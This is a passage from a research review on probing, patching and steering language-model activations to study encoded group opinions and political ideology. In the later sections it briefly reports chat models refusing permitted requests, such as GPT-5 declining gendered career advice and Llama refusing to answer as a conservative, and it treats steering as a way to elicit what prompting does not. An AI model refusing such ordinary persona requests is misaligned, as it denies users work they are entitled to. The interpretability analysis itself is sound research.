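Correcting overconfidence alone can greatly reduce KL divergence. If 65% of a group says yes and the model gives "yes" a probability of 95%, the divergence is 0.43. A 50/50 guess, which requires no knowledge of the group or the question, has a divergence of 0.05, almost 90% lower. This may partly explain why the improvement was largest for Vicuna, a chat model, since post-training often makes models overconfident. A researcher can check how much of the gain comes from correcting overconfidence by flattening the model's own probabilities and comparing the probe's predictions with the flattened ones.

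Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, made this comparison on the base version of Mistral-7B, using 15 Pew surveys and groups defined by two attributes, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. For groups defined by age and party, flattening reduced the distance from the real answers only from 0.300 to 0.298, while a probe reduced it to 0.211. Overconfidence therefore explains very little of the gap in that model. Robbani measured Wasserstein distance, which penalizes overconfidence less than KL does, so this result doesn't settle how much of Jahanparast and colleagues' improvement comes from better calibration.

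The size of the gap also depends on how the model gives its answers. The chat models that Meister and colleagues tested matched human distributions better when they stated percentages than when they were scored on letter probabilities, and Liu and colleagues showed that the two methods can even give different most likely answers. Asking for percentages may therefore recover some of the information that a probe finds but letter probabilities miss. A fair test would compare the probe's results with the model's answers in whichever format works best.

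Jahanparast and colleagues describe their probes as competitive with fine-tuning while requiring nearly 300 times less computation. According to the online summary, the probes achieved at least 85% of the improvement from fine-tuning with LoRA. The summary gives the ratio as 278, measured in trained parameters. The saving in computing time may be quite different, because both methods have to run the full model on every prompt. Fine-tuning also has to calculate weight updates, usually over several passes, whereas a researcher can record the activations once and reuse them.

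If the 85% figure is right, most of the improvement that SubPOP reports from fine-tuning on survey data wouldn't require the model to form new internal representations, because a simple regression on its existing activations does nearly as well. However, the regression is also trained on survey data, so this doesn't show that the model already encoded the groups' answers before fine-tuning.

### Where the gap arises

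Training a separate probe on each layer shows at which layer opinions become predictable. Jahanparast and colleagues found that knowledge of opinions emerges rapidly in the middle layers. According to the summary, it emerges at roughly layers 10 to 15 of 32 and is not lost in later layers, and probes on the final layer did as well as the best ones.

"Emerges" here means that a simple regression can read the opinions. The prompt contains the group's name and the question, so both are already available at the first layer. The middle layers seem to combine them in a way that tracks how people answer. A more powerful probe might do some of that combining itself, so the information would seem to emerge earlier. According to the summary, the softmax regression and a small neural network performed almost the same on average (a difference of 0.005 in KL), which suggests that the extra power added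 little here.

After the last layer comes the *unembedding*, a matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for every token the model could produce next. Leaving out a rescaling step, the probability of token *v* is

p(*v*) ∝ exp(*u_v* · *x_L*),

where *x_L* is the residual stream after the last layer and *u_v* is the matrix's row for that token. Jahanparast and colleagues identify this step as the source of the discrepancy between internal knowledge and outputs. The reasoning is that if a probe can still read the opinions from *x_L* but the answers don't reflect them, the unembedding is the only step left where they could get lost.

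The researchers then trained only the model's unembedding. According to the summary, this cut Llama's KL by 61.8% on two-option questions and 46.4% on three-option questions, close to the 66% and 52% from probing. The improvement was reportedly 75–78% of that from full LoRA fine-tuning.

This result adds less than it seems to, because retraining the unembedding was very likely to work once a probe on the last layer had worked. For the answer letters, the unembedding formula is the same as the probe's, with *u* in place of θ, so training the unembedding rows for those letters on survey answers is almost the same as fitting a probe to the last layer.

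The earlier layers could just as well be at fault as the unembedding. The unembedding's rows for A and B have to work for every text in which those letters appear, and the earlier layers may not write the group's opinion in a form that those rows can use. Suh and colleagues' fine-tune supports this reading, because it greatly improved the answers by changing only matrices inside the layers. The safest conclusion is that the last layer and the unembedding fit together poorly for this task, and that changing either can help.

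Xia, Tang and Li (2026), in *Ideology as a Problem*, found a similar mismatch on a different task. They had Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B label tweets on twelve topics as left, centre or right. Given no examples, Qwen labelled almost everything "left". Yet on the two topics they plotted, the activations for left, centre and right tweets lay roughly in that order in both models.

Xia and colleagues then left the models unchanged and trained a small correction on 20% of the labelled tweets. The correction uses the activations to adjust the scores of the three labels.

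| Model | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, corrected | Macro-F1, no examples | Macro-F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44.9% | 65.9% | 36.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.0% | 66.8% | 37.4 | 50.8 |

Some labels are much more common than others, so the correction could raise accuracy just by favouring the common ones. Macro-F1 gives each label equal weight, and its rise of 12 to 13 points suggests that the correction also learnt to distinguish between tweets with different labels. But labelling a tweet is closer to a recognition test than to answering as a group, so the study doesn't show that the correction would make either model more steerable.

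### Why a gap in a base model matters

A base model hasn't been trained to refuse, stay neutral or prefer one side. If a probe on its activations predicts a group's answers better than the model's own output does, post-training can't be the cause. Provided that the probe didn't learn the answers from its own training data, the better explanation is that the model came out of pretraining with information about the group's opinions that it fails to use in its output.

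Robbani's results for Mistral-7B are a clear case of such a gap because the model was a base model. In all six types of group studied, the probes came 22–30% closer to the survey answers than the model's output did. Jahanparast and colleagues may also have used base models, since the names Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B usually refer to base models, but the online summary doesn't specify the versions.

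Pretraining could plausibly leave such a gap. In much of the text where a letter follows a list of options, such as exams and quizzes, only one letter is right. Pretraining therefore does little to make the base model's probabilities for A and B match the shares of a population that choose each answer, whereas the probe is trained on those shares. Part of the gap may exist only because the base model was doing a different task from the one the tester had in mind.

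A gap in the base model also doesn't rule out post-training as a cause of the chat model's failures, since the chat model may have inherited the read-out failure and acquired a trained disposition as well. A researcher could separate the two by fitting a new probe to each version of the model, using the same questions. Each version needs its own probe because post-training may rearrange the activations, so a probe fitted to the base model could fail on the chat model even if no information was lost. If the two probes scored equally well but the chat model gave worse answers, that would suggest that post-training left the information in place but weakened its influence on the answers. If the chat model's probe also scored worse, post-training might have erased some of the information.

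### Forecasting elections from party directions

A probe trained on survey answers may have learnt only those answers. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, avoided this problem by training their probes on the positions of political parties and then using them to predict how groups of voters behave. They call this method *mechanistic forecasting*. They tested it on past elections in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. They used seven models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus Qwen 3 14B. In total, they examined over 24 million configurations across personas, prompts, models and countries.

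They first collected parties' positions from websites that help voters choose a party, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat. They then trained a linear probe for each party to recognise its positions from a model's activations. The probes' F1 scores, which penalise both misses and false alarms, were above 96% on the 10% of positions held out for testing.

Next, they looked for the parts of the model that correspond to each party. Inside each layer, a component called the MLP adds a weighted sum of fixed *value vectors* to the residual stream:

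MLP(*x*) = Σ_i *m_i*(*x*) · *v_i*.

The vectors *v_i* never change, but their weights *m_i* depend on the prompt. The researchers selected the vectors that pointed unusually strongly towards or away from a party's probe direction. They then reversed each vector's contribution and kept only the vectors whose reversal made the party's name less likely in the output.

Finally, they gave the models descriptions of voters, with attributes such as age, education, income and views on immigration, in ten wordings. They measured how strongly each description activated each party's vectors and averaged the results over the voters in each category. They then compared these internal signals and the models' output probabilities with national election surveys, and counted a win whenever the internal signals were closer to the survey than the output probabilities were.

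The internal signals did best on demographic attributes. In the United States and the United Kingdom, they usually beat the output probabilities on age, education and employment. They did very well on household income in Canada but had mixed results on it in the United States. They did less well on demographic attributes in New Zealand.

Results for opinions varied more between countries. Political orientation produced the most wins in the United Kingdom and far fewer in the Netherlands. In Germany, the internal signals had few wins on immigration despite good results on demographics. In New Zealand, they did better on immigration and inequality than on demographics.

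The probes were not trained on data about how people voted, so any correct link they show between, say, age and party must come from the model. In this respect, a win for these probes is cleaner evidence that the knowledge was already in the model than a good score from a probe trained on survey answers.

However, the internal signals could also be more accurate than the outputs because they distinguish voters *less*. Ball and colleagues compare the make-up of each party's support, such as the share in each age group, and they sample personas to match the real population. A signal that responded equally to everyone would probably give every party the age profile of the whole electorate. Suppose 20% of all voters and 18% of one party's voters are under 30. The uninformative signal would give an estimate of 20% for that party, which is closer than the 40% from an output that exaggerated the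 party's appeal to the young. Comparing both methods with the profile of the whole electorate would reveal such cases.

In most countries, reading the activations beat using the outputs more often for the instruction-tuned models than for their base versions. Ball and colleagues conclude that alignment moves the outputs away from the survey results. That fits a gap that exists before post-training and then grows. But a win rate doesn't measure the size of the gap, and the outputs would also lose more often if post-training had only made them more concentrated.

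It is also unclear whether a user could tell in advance when to trust the internal signals. Ball and colleagues suggest using them when the output probabilities are spread over many categories. But they focused that analysis on cases where the internal signals had already given better estimates, so it shows where the improvement is large but gives little idea of how often the rule would pick the worse method. They also report that the internal signals improved the estimate for at least some categories for nearly every party and model, but with many categories to compare, some improvements would occur by chance.

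### What the probe may have learnt for itself

Freezing the model stops it from learning anything new, but the probe still learns from its training data. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) notes that high accuracy alone doesn't show whether the activations contained the answer or the probe learnt to predict it.

Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* as a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied probes that read grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. In the control task, every word gets a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The labels have no connection to grammar, so the probe has to memorise them. The probe's *selectivity* is

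selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that gets 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points, so it could have memorised most of what it gets right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that low selectivity leaves it unclear whether a probe relied on spurious features. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy on the noun-and-verb task. This is a good reason to use a simple regression for opinions too, especially as the more complex probe seems to have gained almost nothing there.

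Control tasks can be misleading too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reads grammatical information by prompting the model. The method scored 74% on a control task in which each word always has the same random label. That was only about 20 points below its score on the real task, which made it look like the least selective method, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't help with a random task. Activations usually identify the current word, which makes its label easier to learn.

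A probe for group opinions needs a control designed for the shortcut it might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, trained probes to predict whether an activation copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help the model reach the right answer. Activations from early steps help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the step's position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes beat these controls by 0.28 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

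The equivalent for surveys is to shuffle the groups' answers within each question. A control probe trained on the shuffled answers can still learn how people in general respond, but not how the groups differ. Suppose the model's own answers have an error of 0.30, the control probe 0.12 and the real probe 0.10, all measured against the groups' real answers to new questions. The real probe improves on the model's answers by 0.20, but only 0.02 of that depends on which group gave which answers. This control matters because Robbani's tests suggest that probes improve mostly by learning about the questions rather than the groups.

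What a researcher holds out also determines what the probe could have learnt.

| Held out for testing | What the probe can still learn in training |
|---|---|
| Random pairs of a group and a question | How other groups answered the same question, and how the group answers other questions |
| Whole questions | How each group tends to answer |
| Whole groups | How other groups answered the same questions |
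| Both groups and questions | How activations relate to answers in general |

According to the online summary, Jahanparast and colleagues held out questions. Robbani held out groups instead, so the probe was trained on other groups' answers to every test question. The strictest of the four tests holds out both, so the probe can't rely on having memorized either the groups or the questions. As with fine-tuning, the held-out topics and groups still have to differ in kind from those used in training. Pew often returns to the same subjects, so a new question on background checks is a weak test for a probe trained on other gun questions.

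Probes for other properties have failed this sort of test. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) re-examined two methods for reading from a model's activations whether it takes a statement to be true, and found that both failed to generalise "in very basic ways". A basic test of an opinion probe would be to reword a question or reverse the order of its answer options. This doesn't change the group's views, so the probe's prediction for each answer should hardly change.

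## Whether the model uses what can be read from it

A probe can find information in a model's activations that has no effect on the model's answers. To diagnose a read-out failure, a researcher therefore has to show that the information is present and also that it doesn't reach the output. Robbani attempts both in a single-author preprint from August 2026, which separates three properties:

- *Readable*: a probe can predict a group's survey answers from the activations.
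- *Faithfully arranged*: groups that answer surveys alike have similar activations, and groups that disagree have dissimilar ones.
- *Used*: information about the group changes the model's answers.

Jahanparast and colleagues' probes had already given evidence of the first. Robbani tests the other two, but the causal results come from one model, Mistral-7B.

### Two maps of the same groups

Robbani used 169 groups, such as Asian Hindus, each with at least 30 survey respondents. The groups fall into six types, such as age with party. For two groups *i* and *j* of the same type, the survey distance is

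D(*i*, *j*) = (1/|Q|) · Σ_q W(p_i(*q*), p_j(*q*)),

where p_i(*q*) is group *i*'s real distribution of answers to question *q*, W is the Wasserstein distance, and Q contains up to 300 questions that both groups answered.

For the internal distances, Robbani gave the model prompts that described a group but contained no survey question, and compared the activations for each pair of groups. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. It is 1 if the pairs have the same order in both sets, from most alike to most different, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

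Robbani computed this score at 1,089 places in the model, most of them *attention heads*, components that carry information from one token to another. With so many places, the best score will be high partly by luck. To measure this effect, Robbani shuffled the group labels in the survey data, which removes any real match. In 5% of the shuffles, the best of the 1,024 heads still scored at least 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the type of group. For all six types, the best score with the real labels was higher than the shuffled threshold for that type.

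Two further checks chose the best head on part of the data and scored it on the rest, with one holding out a prompt wording and the other holding out half of the groups. The correlations reached 0.63 for age with party and for education with income, but only 0.21 to 0.32 for race with religion. Wording also made a large difference for race with religion, where the best head scored 0.16 with one prompt and 0.45 with another.

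Some of the match comes from the words in the prompts. "High school" and "college" are closer in meaning than "high school" and "postgraduate", and the groups' opinions may follow the same order. Robbani removed the part of the correlation that a small text-similarity model could explain. For one head that did well across all six types, the correlation for education with income fell from 0.67 to 0.35. For race with religion, it fell to 0.23 and was no longer statistically significant. The other four types kept correlations of 0.37 to 0.59, so word similarity doesn't explain the whole map. A second model, Qwen3-8B, gave similar results, and race with religion was again the weakest.

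### Swapping the identity in the prompt

The simplest test of use is to replace the whole identity in the prompt and see how far the answers move. Robbani asked the model each question as group A and as group B, and measured how much closer the second answer was to B's real answers:

shift = W(p̂_A, p_B) − W(p̂_B, p_B),

where p̂ is the model's predicted distribution and p the real one. If the model answered perfectly for both groups, the shift would equal the real distance between them. The average shift was about 0.004, while the model's total error was about 0.37. Changing the identity therefore moved the predictions by under 2% of their error. In one example, people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 really differed by 11 percentage points, and the swap moved the model's answer by 1.7.

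Robbani repeated the test on other questions with the base model and with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model. The averages were 3.2% of the base model's error and 3.9% of the chat model's.

| Type of group | Match with the survey map | Swap, base model | Swap, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 1.6% | 3.4% |
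| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 1.2% | 2.9% |

A trained disposition can't explain why the base model barely responded to the group, and post-training didn't weaken the response overall. The chat model's answers moved by 3.9% of its error and the base model's by 3.2%, but the chat model's error was nearly twice as large (0.66 against 0.37), so its answers moved about twice as far. They also moved in the right direction more often. In 64% of pairs, the chat model's answer for a group was closer to that group's real answers than to the other group's, while the base model did little better than chance in most types. The chat model is version 0.2 and the base model version 0.1, so they may not be an exact pair.

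These percentages come from letter probabilities, which can miss knowledge that appears when a model states percentages. Other chat models respond more strongly to identity than Mistral-7B does. The eleven that Wang, Shan and Ku tested with full demographic profiles had a median group separation of about 0.2. Mistral-7B may be an extreme case of a common problem. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) also reports that, on political, moral and visual tasks, models often give similar answers for groups whose human answers are very different.

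A small average effect can also hide larger effects in opposite directions. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models, including 11 matched base and chat pairs, rate texts for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy. They compared the models' ratings to those of real annotators, with and without the annotators' demographic profile in the prompt. Averaged over groups, adding the profile made little difference to how closely the chat models matched the annotators. But it moved their ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, most strongly on offensiveness.

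Occhipinti and colleagues found this asymmetry only in the chat models, so they name instruction tuning as a possible source. Chat models tend to give more concentrated answers, which could distort the comparison, so they also checked the result with a measure that depends only on the most likely rating. The identity affected these models' answers, sometimes making them worse, but a tester who saw only the average might have mistaken this for a read-out failure.

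### The group-blind baseline

Mistral-7B may hardly respond to the group, but even a probe that read only the 128 numbers from a single attention head came 21–31% closer to the survey answers than the model's own output did. Comparing the probes with a group-blind baseline casts doubt on whether this gap reflects knowledge about groups that the model fails to use.

Robbani's baseline predicts a group's answers to a question by averaging the other groups' real answers to it. The table gives the error for the two types of group with the most faithful maps.

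| Prediction | Age and party | Education and income |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Group-blind baseline | 0.133 | 0.135 |

The baseline beat every probe by a wide margin. The comparison is reasonably fair, because the probes had also trained on other groups' answers to these questions. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), two of the five models given personas were further from the real answers on OpinionQA than even a random baseline, a much easier standard.

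Most of the variation in survey answers is between questions rather than between groups. Suppose 90% of Americans support one policy and 20% support another, with groups differing by about five points on each. A probe that learns only that the first policy is popular will predict every group fairly well. If the model's own answers are near 50% for both policies, the probe will seem to have uncovered a lot of hidden knowledge about groups, when it has only learnt which policies are popular overall.

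Robbani tested this by ranking the groups on each question by their predicted opinion and comparing that ranking with the real one. Leaving each group out of an average reverses the order. If three groups support a policy at 70%, 50% and 30%, the averages of the other two groups are 40%, 50% and 60% respectively. To avoid this, Robbani used half the groups for training and the other half for testing.

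The probe on the whole of layer 11 recovered almost none of the real order, with correlations of 0.02 to 0.07. The single head scored between −0.05 and 0.07. The model's own answers did at least as well as either, at 0.06 to 0.11. Survey noise doesn't explain these low correlations, since two samples of real respondents would correlate at 0.81 to 0.86. The probes were better than the model at predicting what people think overall, but no better at predicting who holds which view.

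This is consistent with the faithful map, because the map only describes how far apart groups are on average over hundreds of questions. A model could place young Democrats far from older Republicans without encoding which group is more likely to support a carbon tax. Robbani also found that the map weakened in five of the six types when the prompt contained a survey question. For education with income, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.10.

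The probe results are therefore weaker evidence against missing knowledge than they first appear. A model that has learnt which groups are alike, but not what each one thinks about a particular policy, would produce the same pattern. The knowledge might also exist in other layers, since the probes read only layers 1 and 11 of 32, and in Jahanparast and colleagues' study opinions became readable only in the middle layers. A probe trained to reduce total error can also miss small differences between groups, because they add little to that error. A better test would be to train probes at every layer to predict how far each group departs from the average answer to a question. The group-blind baseline would then score zero, so any success would have to come from information about groups.

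### Activation patching

*Activation patching* tests whether information at a particular place in a model affects its answer. A researcher runs the model on a prompt about a donor group and saves some of the activations. The researcher then runs it on the same question about another group and replaces the corresponding activations with the saved ones:

*x* ← *x* + α(*d* − *x*),

where *x* is the activation in the second run, *d* is the donor's, and α = 1 replaces *x* completely. If the answer moves towards the donor group's views, the copied activations carried information that the model uses.

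Robbani first patched one to three heads at the last token, and the answers didn't change. That result means little, because replacing the entire identity in the prompt had barely changed them either. In a stronger test, Robbani replaced the output of all 32 heads in layer 11 where the prompt states the identity, so the change could affect everything after it. Robbani used 12 pairs of groups for each type and the 20 questions on which each pair disagreed most.

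For age with party, this recovered 41% of the effect of a full identity swap. The prediction moved in the right direction in 59% of trials, compared with 32% when Robbani patched a randomly chosen head. But questions about the same pair of groups aren't independent, so each type provides 12 independent observations, not 240. With 12 observations, the result (*p* = 0.019) was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

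Patching layer 11 for race with ideology gave the one clear result, recovering 42% of the swap effect (*p* = 0.002). Race with ideology has one of the weakest internal maps of the six types. Education with income has one of the best, but patching it showed no clear effect at any layer. A good map is therefore not a reliable sign that the model uses it, although six types are too few to estimate how map quality and use are related.

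Patching only the head that had a good map in all six types never significantly shifted predictions in the right direction. For race with religion, it moved predictions slightly *away* from the donor group's real answers on average, and it did worse than patching a randomly chosen head in all 12 pairs. General damage to the model doesn't seem to explain this, because when Robbani scrambled the order of the donor's 128 numbers, the output changed twice as much but in no consistent direction. A stronger patch is not always a fairer test, since five times the normal strength also moved predictions the wrong way in all three types tested.

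The failed patches are weaker evidence than the successful one. Replacing the heads' output in one layer leaves the original group's name in the prompt, where other layers can still read it. If the model stores the group's identity in several layers, patching one may do little even though the model relies on that information. Robbani tried two layers together for one type and gained almost nothing, but didn't try this for education with income, where the question matters most. A clearer test would patch several layers at once in a model whose answers change substantially when the prompt names a different group.

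### Demographic cues that models pick up

A model can also infer a group that no one has named. Studies of these inferences look at the user's own identity rather than requests to speak for a group, but they show that information about a group can be present in a model and affect only some of its answers.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, wrote conversations in which a user mentions foods, hobbies or traits that people stereotypically associate with a group. A probe on Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian after 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian content and 7.4% of neutral ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Yet when the user asked directly about their race, gender, age or social class, none of the three chat models tested named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time.

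The inference still had an effect. When a user who had mentioned such items asked Llama for a story about a festival from "my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. A direct question can therefore miss information that shapes other answers. The silence could come from a trained reluctance to guess at someone's race, or it could simply be a reasonable answer when the user had given no explicit information about it.

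A similar contrast appears in career advice. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that GPT-5 declined over 98% of requests for advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. But when its stored notes on the user mentioned a sport associated with men, it chose the stereotypically male occupation from a pair 82.7% of the time, compared with 62.5% when the notes mentioned a sport associated with women. The sport evidently affected the advice, even though GPT-5 almost always declined to base advice on a stated gender. GPT-5's activations aren't public, so the experiment can't show whether the model inferred the user's gender or linked the sports to the jobs directly.

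Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, linked such effects to activations in open chat models. They compared film recommendations after matched conversations with and without demographic cues. Where cues changed the recommendations most, larger changes in activations tended to accompany larger changes in output, with a correlation of up to 0.87. Reversing the part of Qwen3-8B's activations associated with race lowered the share of race-associated films by up to 13 percentage points, while the same intervention in a random direction had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model used information in the race-associated part of its activations, but Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this information may have been the topic of the cue rather than the user's race. A model can recommend a film about Black history after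 a mention of Kwanzaa without inferring anything about the user.

Ordinary conversations contain much weaker cues. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) asked models to state the user's race. Llama-3.1 and GPT-5.2 identified Black users over 99% of the time when the prompt included their race, but less than 2% of the time from the conversation alone. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in thousands of real conversations. Kimi K2.6 did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of seven attributes. Probes on two much smaller models beat simple baselines only slightly, and only in some later layers.

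Neplenbroek and colleagues added requests for advice to the end of these conversations. The topic of the earlier conversation affected the advice much more than the user's group did. Similarly, Robbani's probes learnt more about questions than about groups. The table gives the average difference between the salaries Gemma 3 12B recommended to two users.

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
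| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Some of the apparent effect of a user's group comes from what members of that group talk about. Younger users, for example, discuss job searches more often, and those conversations lead to lower salary recommendations. Changing the topic added $173 to $194 to the difference in recommended salary, while changing the group added $4 to $25. To separate the two effects, a tester could keep the topic fixed and change only what the request implies about the user. One user might ask for recipes for their family's Kwanzaa celebration, and another for recipes for a Kwanzaa event their catering company is hosting. If both then got the same film recommendations, the topic would be enough to explain them.

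## Steering activations along ideological and demographic directions

Robbani's patches copied a donor's activations whole, including anything unrelated to the donor's group. Activation steering is more selective. A researcher finds a direction in the activations that separates two perspectives, adds some amount of it while the model writes, and checks whether the text moves towards one of them. If a chat model then argues a conservative position that neither the prompt nor any new training supplied, post-training can't have erased that position.

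### How steering works

Let *x* be the activations at one place in the model. The researcher records them for many liberal and many conservative texts and averages each set. The simplest direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

*v* = (μ_C − μ_L) / ‖μ_C − μ_L‖.

At every token the model writes, the researcher then makes the change

*x* ← *x* + α · σ · *v*,

where σ is the amount by which activations normally vary along *v*, and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes towards the conservative side and a negative α towards the liberal side.

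Suppose *x* has only two entries, the liberal average is (0.2, 1.0) and the conservative average is (0.8, 1.8). The difference, (0.6, 0.8), already has length 1. With σ = 0.5 and α = 4, steering adds (1.2, 1.6) to *x*. If the log-odds of opposing stricter gun laws equal the first entry plus half the second, they rise by 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. If they started at −1, they end at +1, and the probability of opposing those laws rises from 27% to 73%.

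The weights of a linear probe can serve as the direction instead, and the choice can matter a lot. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, compared the two on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the probe's direction put them in the right order about 94% of the time, while the difference between averages did so about 72%.

### An ideology direction in chat models

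Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a liberal–conservative direction in three chat models, Llama-2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B-instruct and Vicuna-7B. They asked each model for a statement by each of 552 American politicians, almost all of them members of the 2019–21 Congress. They then trained a probe on every attention head to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score. Political scientists calculate this score from voting records, and it runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

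In each model, the best head's predicted ranking of unseen politicians correlated at about 0.85 with the real one. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the politicians, the best correlation was about 0.15. But the models could have memorised the scores, which are easy to find online, so the researchers applied the probes, without refitting them, to prompts that asked for a report by one of 400 American news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' slant by politically balanced panels. For 411 parties, mostly outside the United States, Llama's correlation was only 0.53. It was above 0.9 in New Zealand and Australia but negative in some other countries, so the direction seems to represent a specifically American idea of left and right.

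Kim and colleagues then added the probes' directions to between 16 and 96 heads while the models wrote statements on nine issues, using prompts that named no perspective. GPT-4o rated the slant of all 1,134 statements, and on a sample of 21 its ratings closely matched the average ratings of a politically mixed group of ten people. With at least 64 heads steered, the correlation between steering strength (α) and how conservative the text sounded was 0.61 for Llama, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. The text shifted in the intended direction on average, but even in Llama, α accounted for only about 37% of the variation in ratings.

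The added direction is the same whatever the topic, so it can't contain an argument about any particular issue. Yet at α = 20, Llama wrote that marriage should be between a man and a woman and appealed to the Bible. That content must have come from what the model had already learned.

Steering also worked on two events from after Llama's training data ended, a 2023 car workers' strike and a law on nuclear energy. The model received a neutral list of facts about each event, and the correlations between α and slant were 0.47 and 0.48, with 21 texts per event. The model can't have been repeating conservative commentary on these events, so it has some ability to apply a political outlook to new facts. The nuclear example required little of that ability, though, because the steered text stressed the law's limits on Russian and Chinese fuel, which were already on the list.

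These results don't show that steering can succeed where a prompt fails. Kim and colleagues didn't report whether the models would have written conservative statements if simply asked to, and they trained their probes on activations from prompts that named politicians. Tam's experiment comes closer to testing a case where prompting fails, because it used the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, which often refused to answer as a conservative in Kabir's tests. When Tam added a single partisan direction at layer 18 of 32, the model completed "Medicare for All would" by calling the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers".

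This makes it less likely that Llama refused because it had no conservative arguments to give. But many of Tam's prompts were unfinished sentences, which a chat model may complete even without steering. A more direct test would be to steer Llama on the prompts it refused and see whether it answers.

### Other tasks and other languages

A direction that changes how a model writes may not change its other political judgements. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, applied Kim and colleagues' method to three chat models and gave them tasks unlike the one used to find the direction. In one task, the models judged whether each of 240 policy statements leaned liberal or conservative. Llama-2 labelled most of the statements conservative when steered to the left and most of them liberal when steered to the right, as if its own position had moved.

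The other models were less consistent. In the table, a negative correlation means that a model steered to the left labeled more statements conservative, as Llama-2 did.

| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

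(The signs follow Zhang's caption. The numerical coding given elsewhere in the paper would reverse them, but the caption agrees with the examples for Llama-2.)

These correlations look stronger than they are because each is calculated from only seven averages, one for each steering strength. A value near 1 or −1 shows a steady trend but not necessarily a large one. Zhang suggests that Llama-3.1 treats ideology and perceived bias as a single dimension, but that doesn't explain why the correlation's sign changes when the number of heads goes from 16 to 32 and changes back at 64.

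In a second task, Zhang told the models to answer as a liberal or a conservative and asked whether that person would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The liberal persona chose Biden at every steering strength, which Zhang calls a rigid alignment effect. But most liberals would choose Biden, so a model that keeps giving that answer is following the prompt. With the conservative persona, steering to the right made Llama-3.1 choose Trump more often, hardly affected Qwen, and unexpectedly made Llama-2 choose Biden more often.

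A failed attempt at steering, like a failed prompt, is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) calls existing steering methods "remarkably brittle" and reports that concepts which seem impossible to steer can become completely steerable after subtle changes in how a researcher extracts the direction. A tester who had tried only Llama-2 on the voting task might have taken the result as proof that the model can't represent a conservative voter, but a change of method could reverse that conclusion.

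A steering direction found in one language can work in others, though with drawbacks. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 propositions, to seven chat models in 14 languages. They steered only Llama-3.1-8B, in five of those languages. They took the difference between its average activations on liberal and conservative English texts and added it to 256 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. In English, this moved the model's test position as intended with all 11 prompt wordings. The English directions also shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

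But the model often stopped giving usable answers in languages other than English. The table shows the average number of refusals and irrelevant replies at α = 25.

| Language | Unsteered | Steered towards conservative | Steered towards liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

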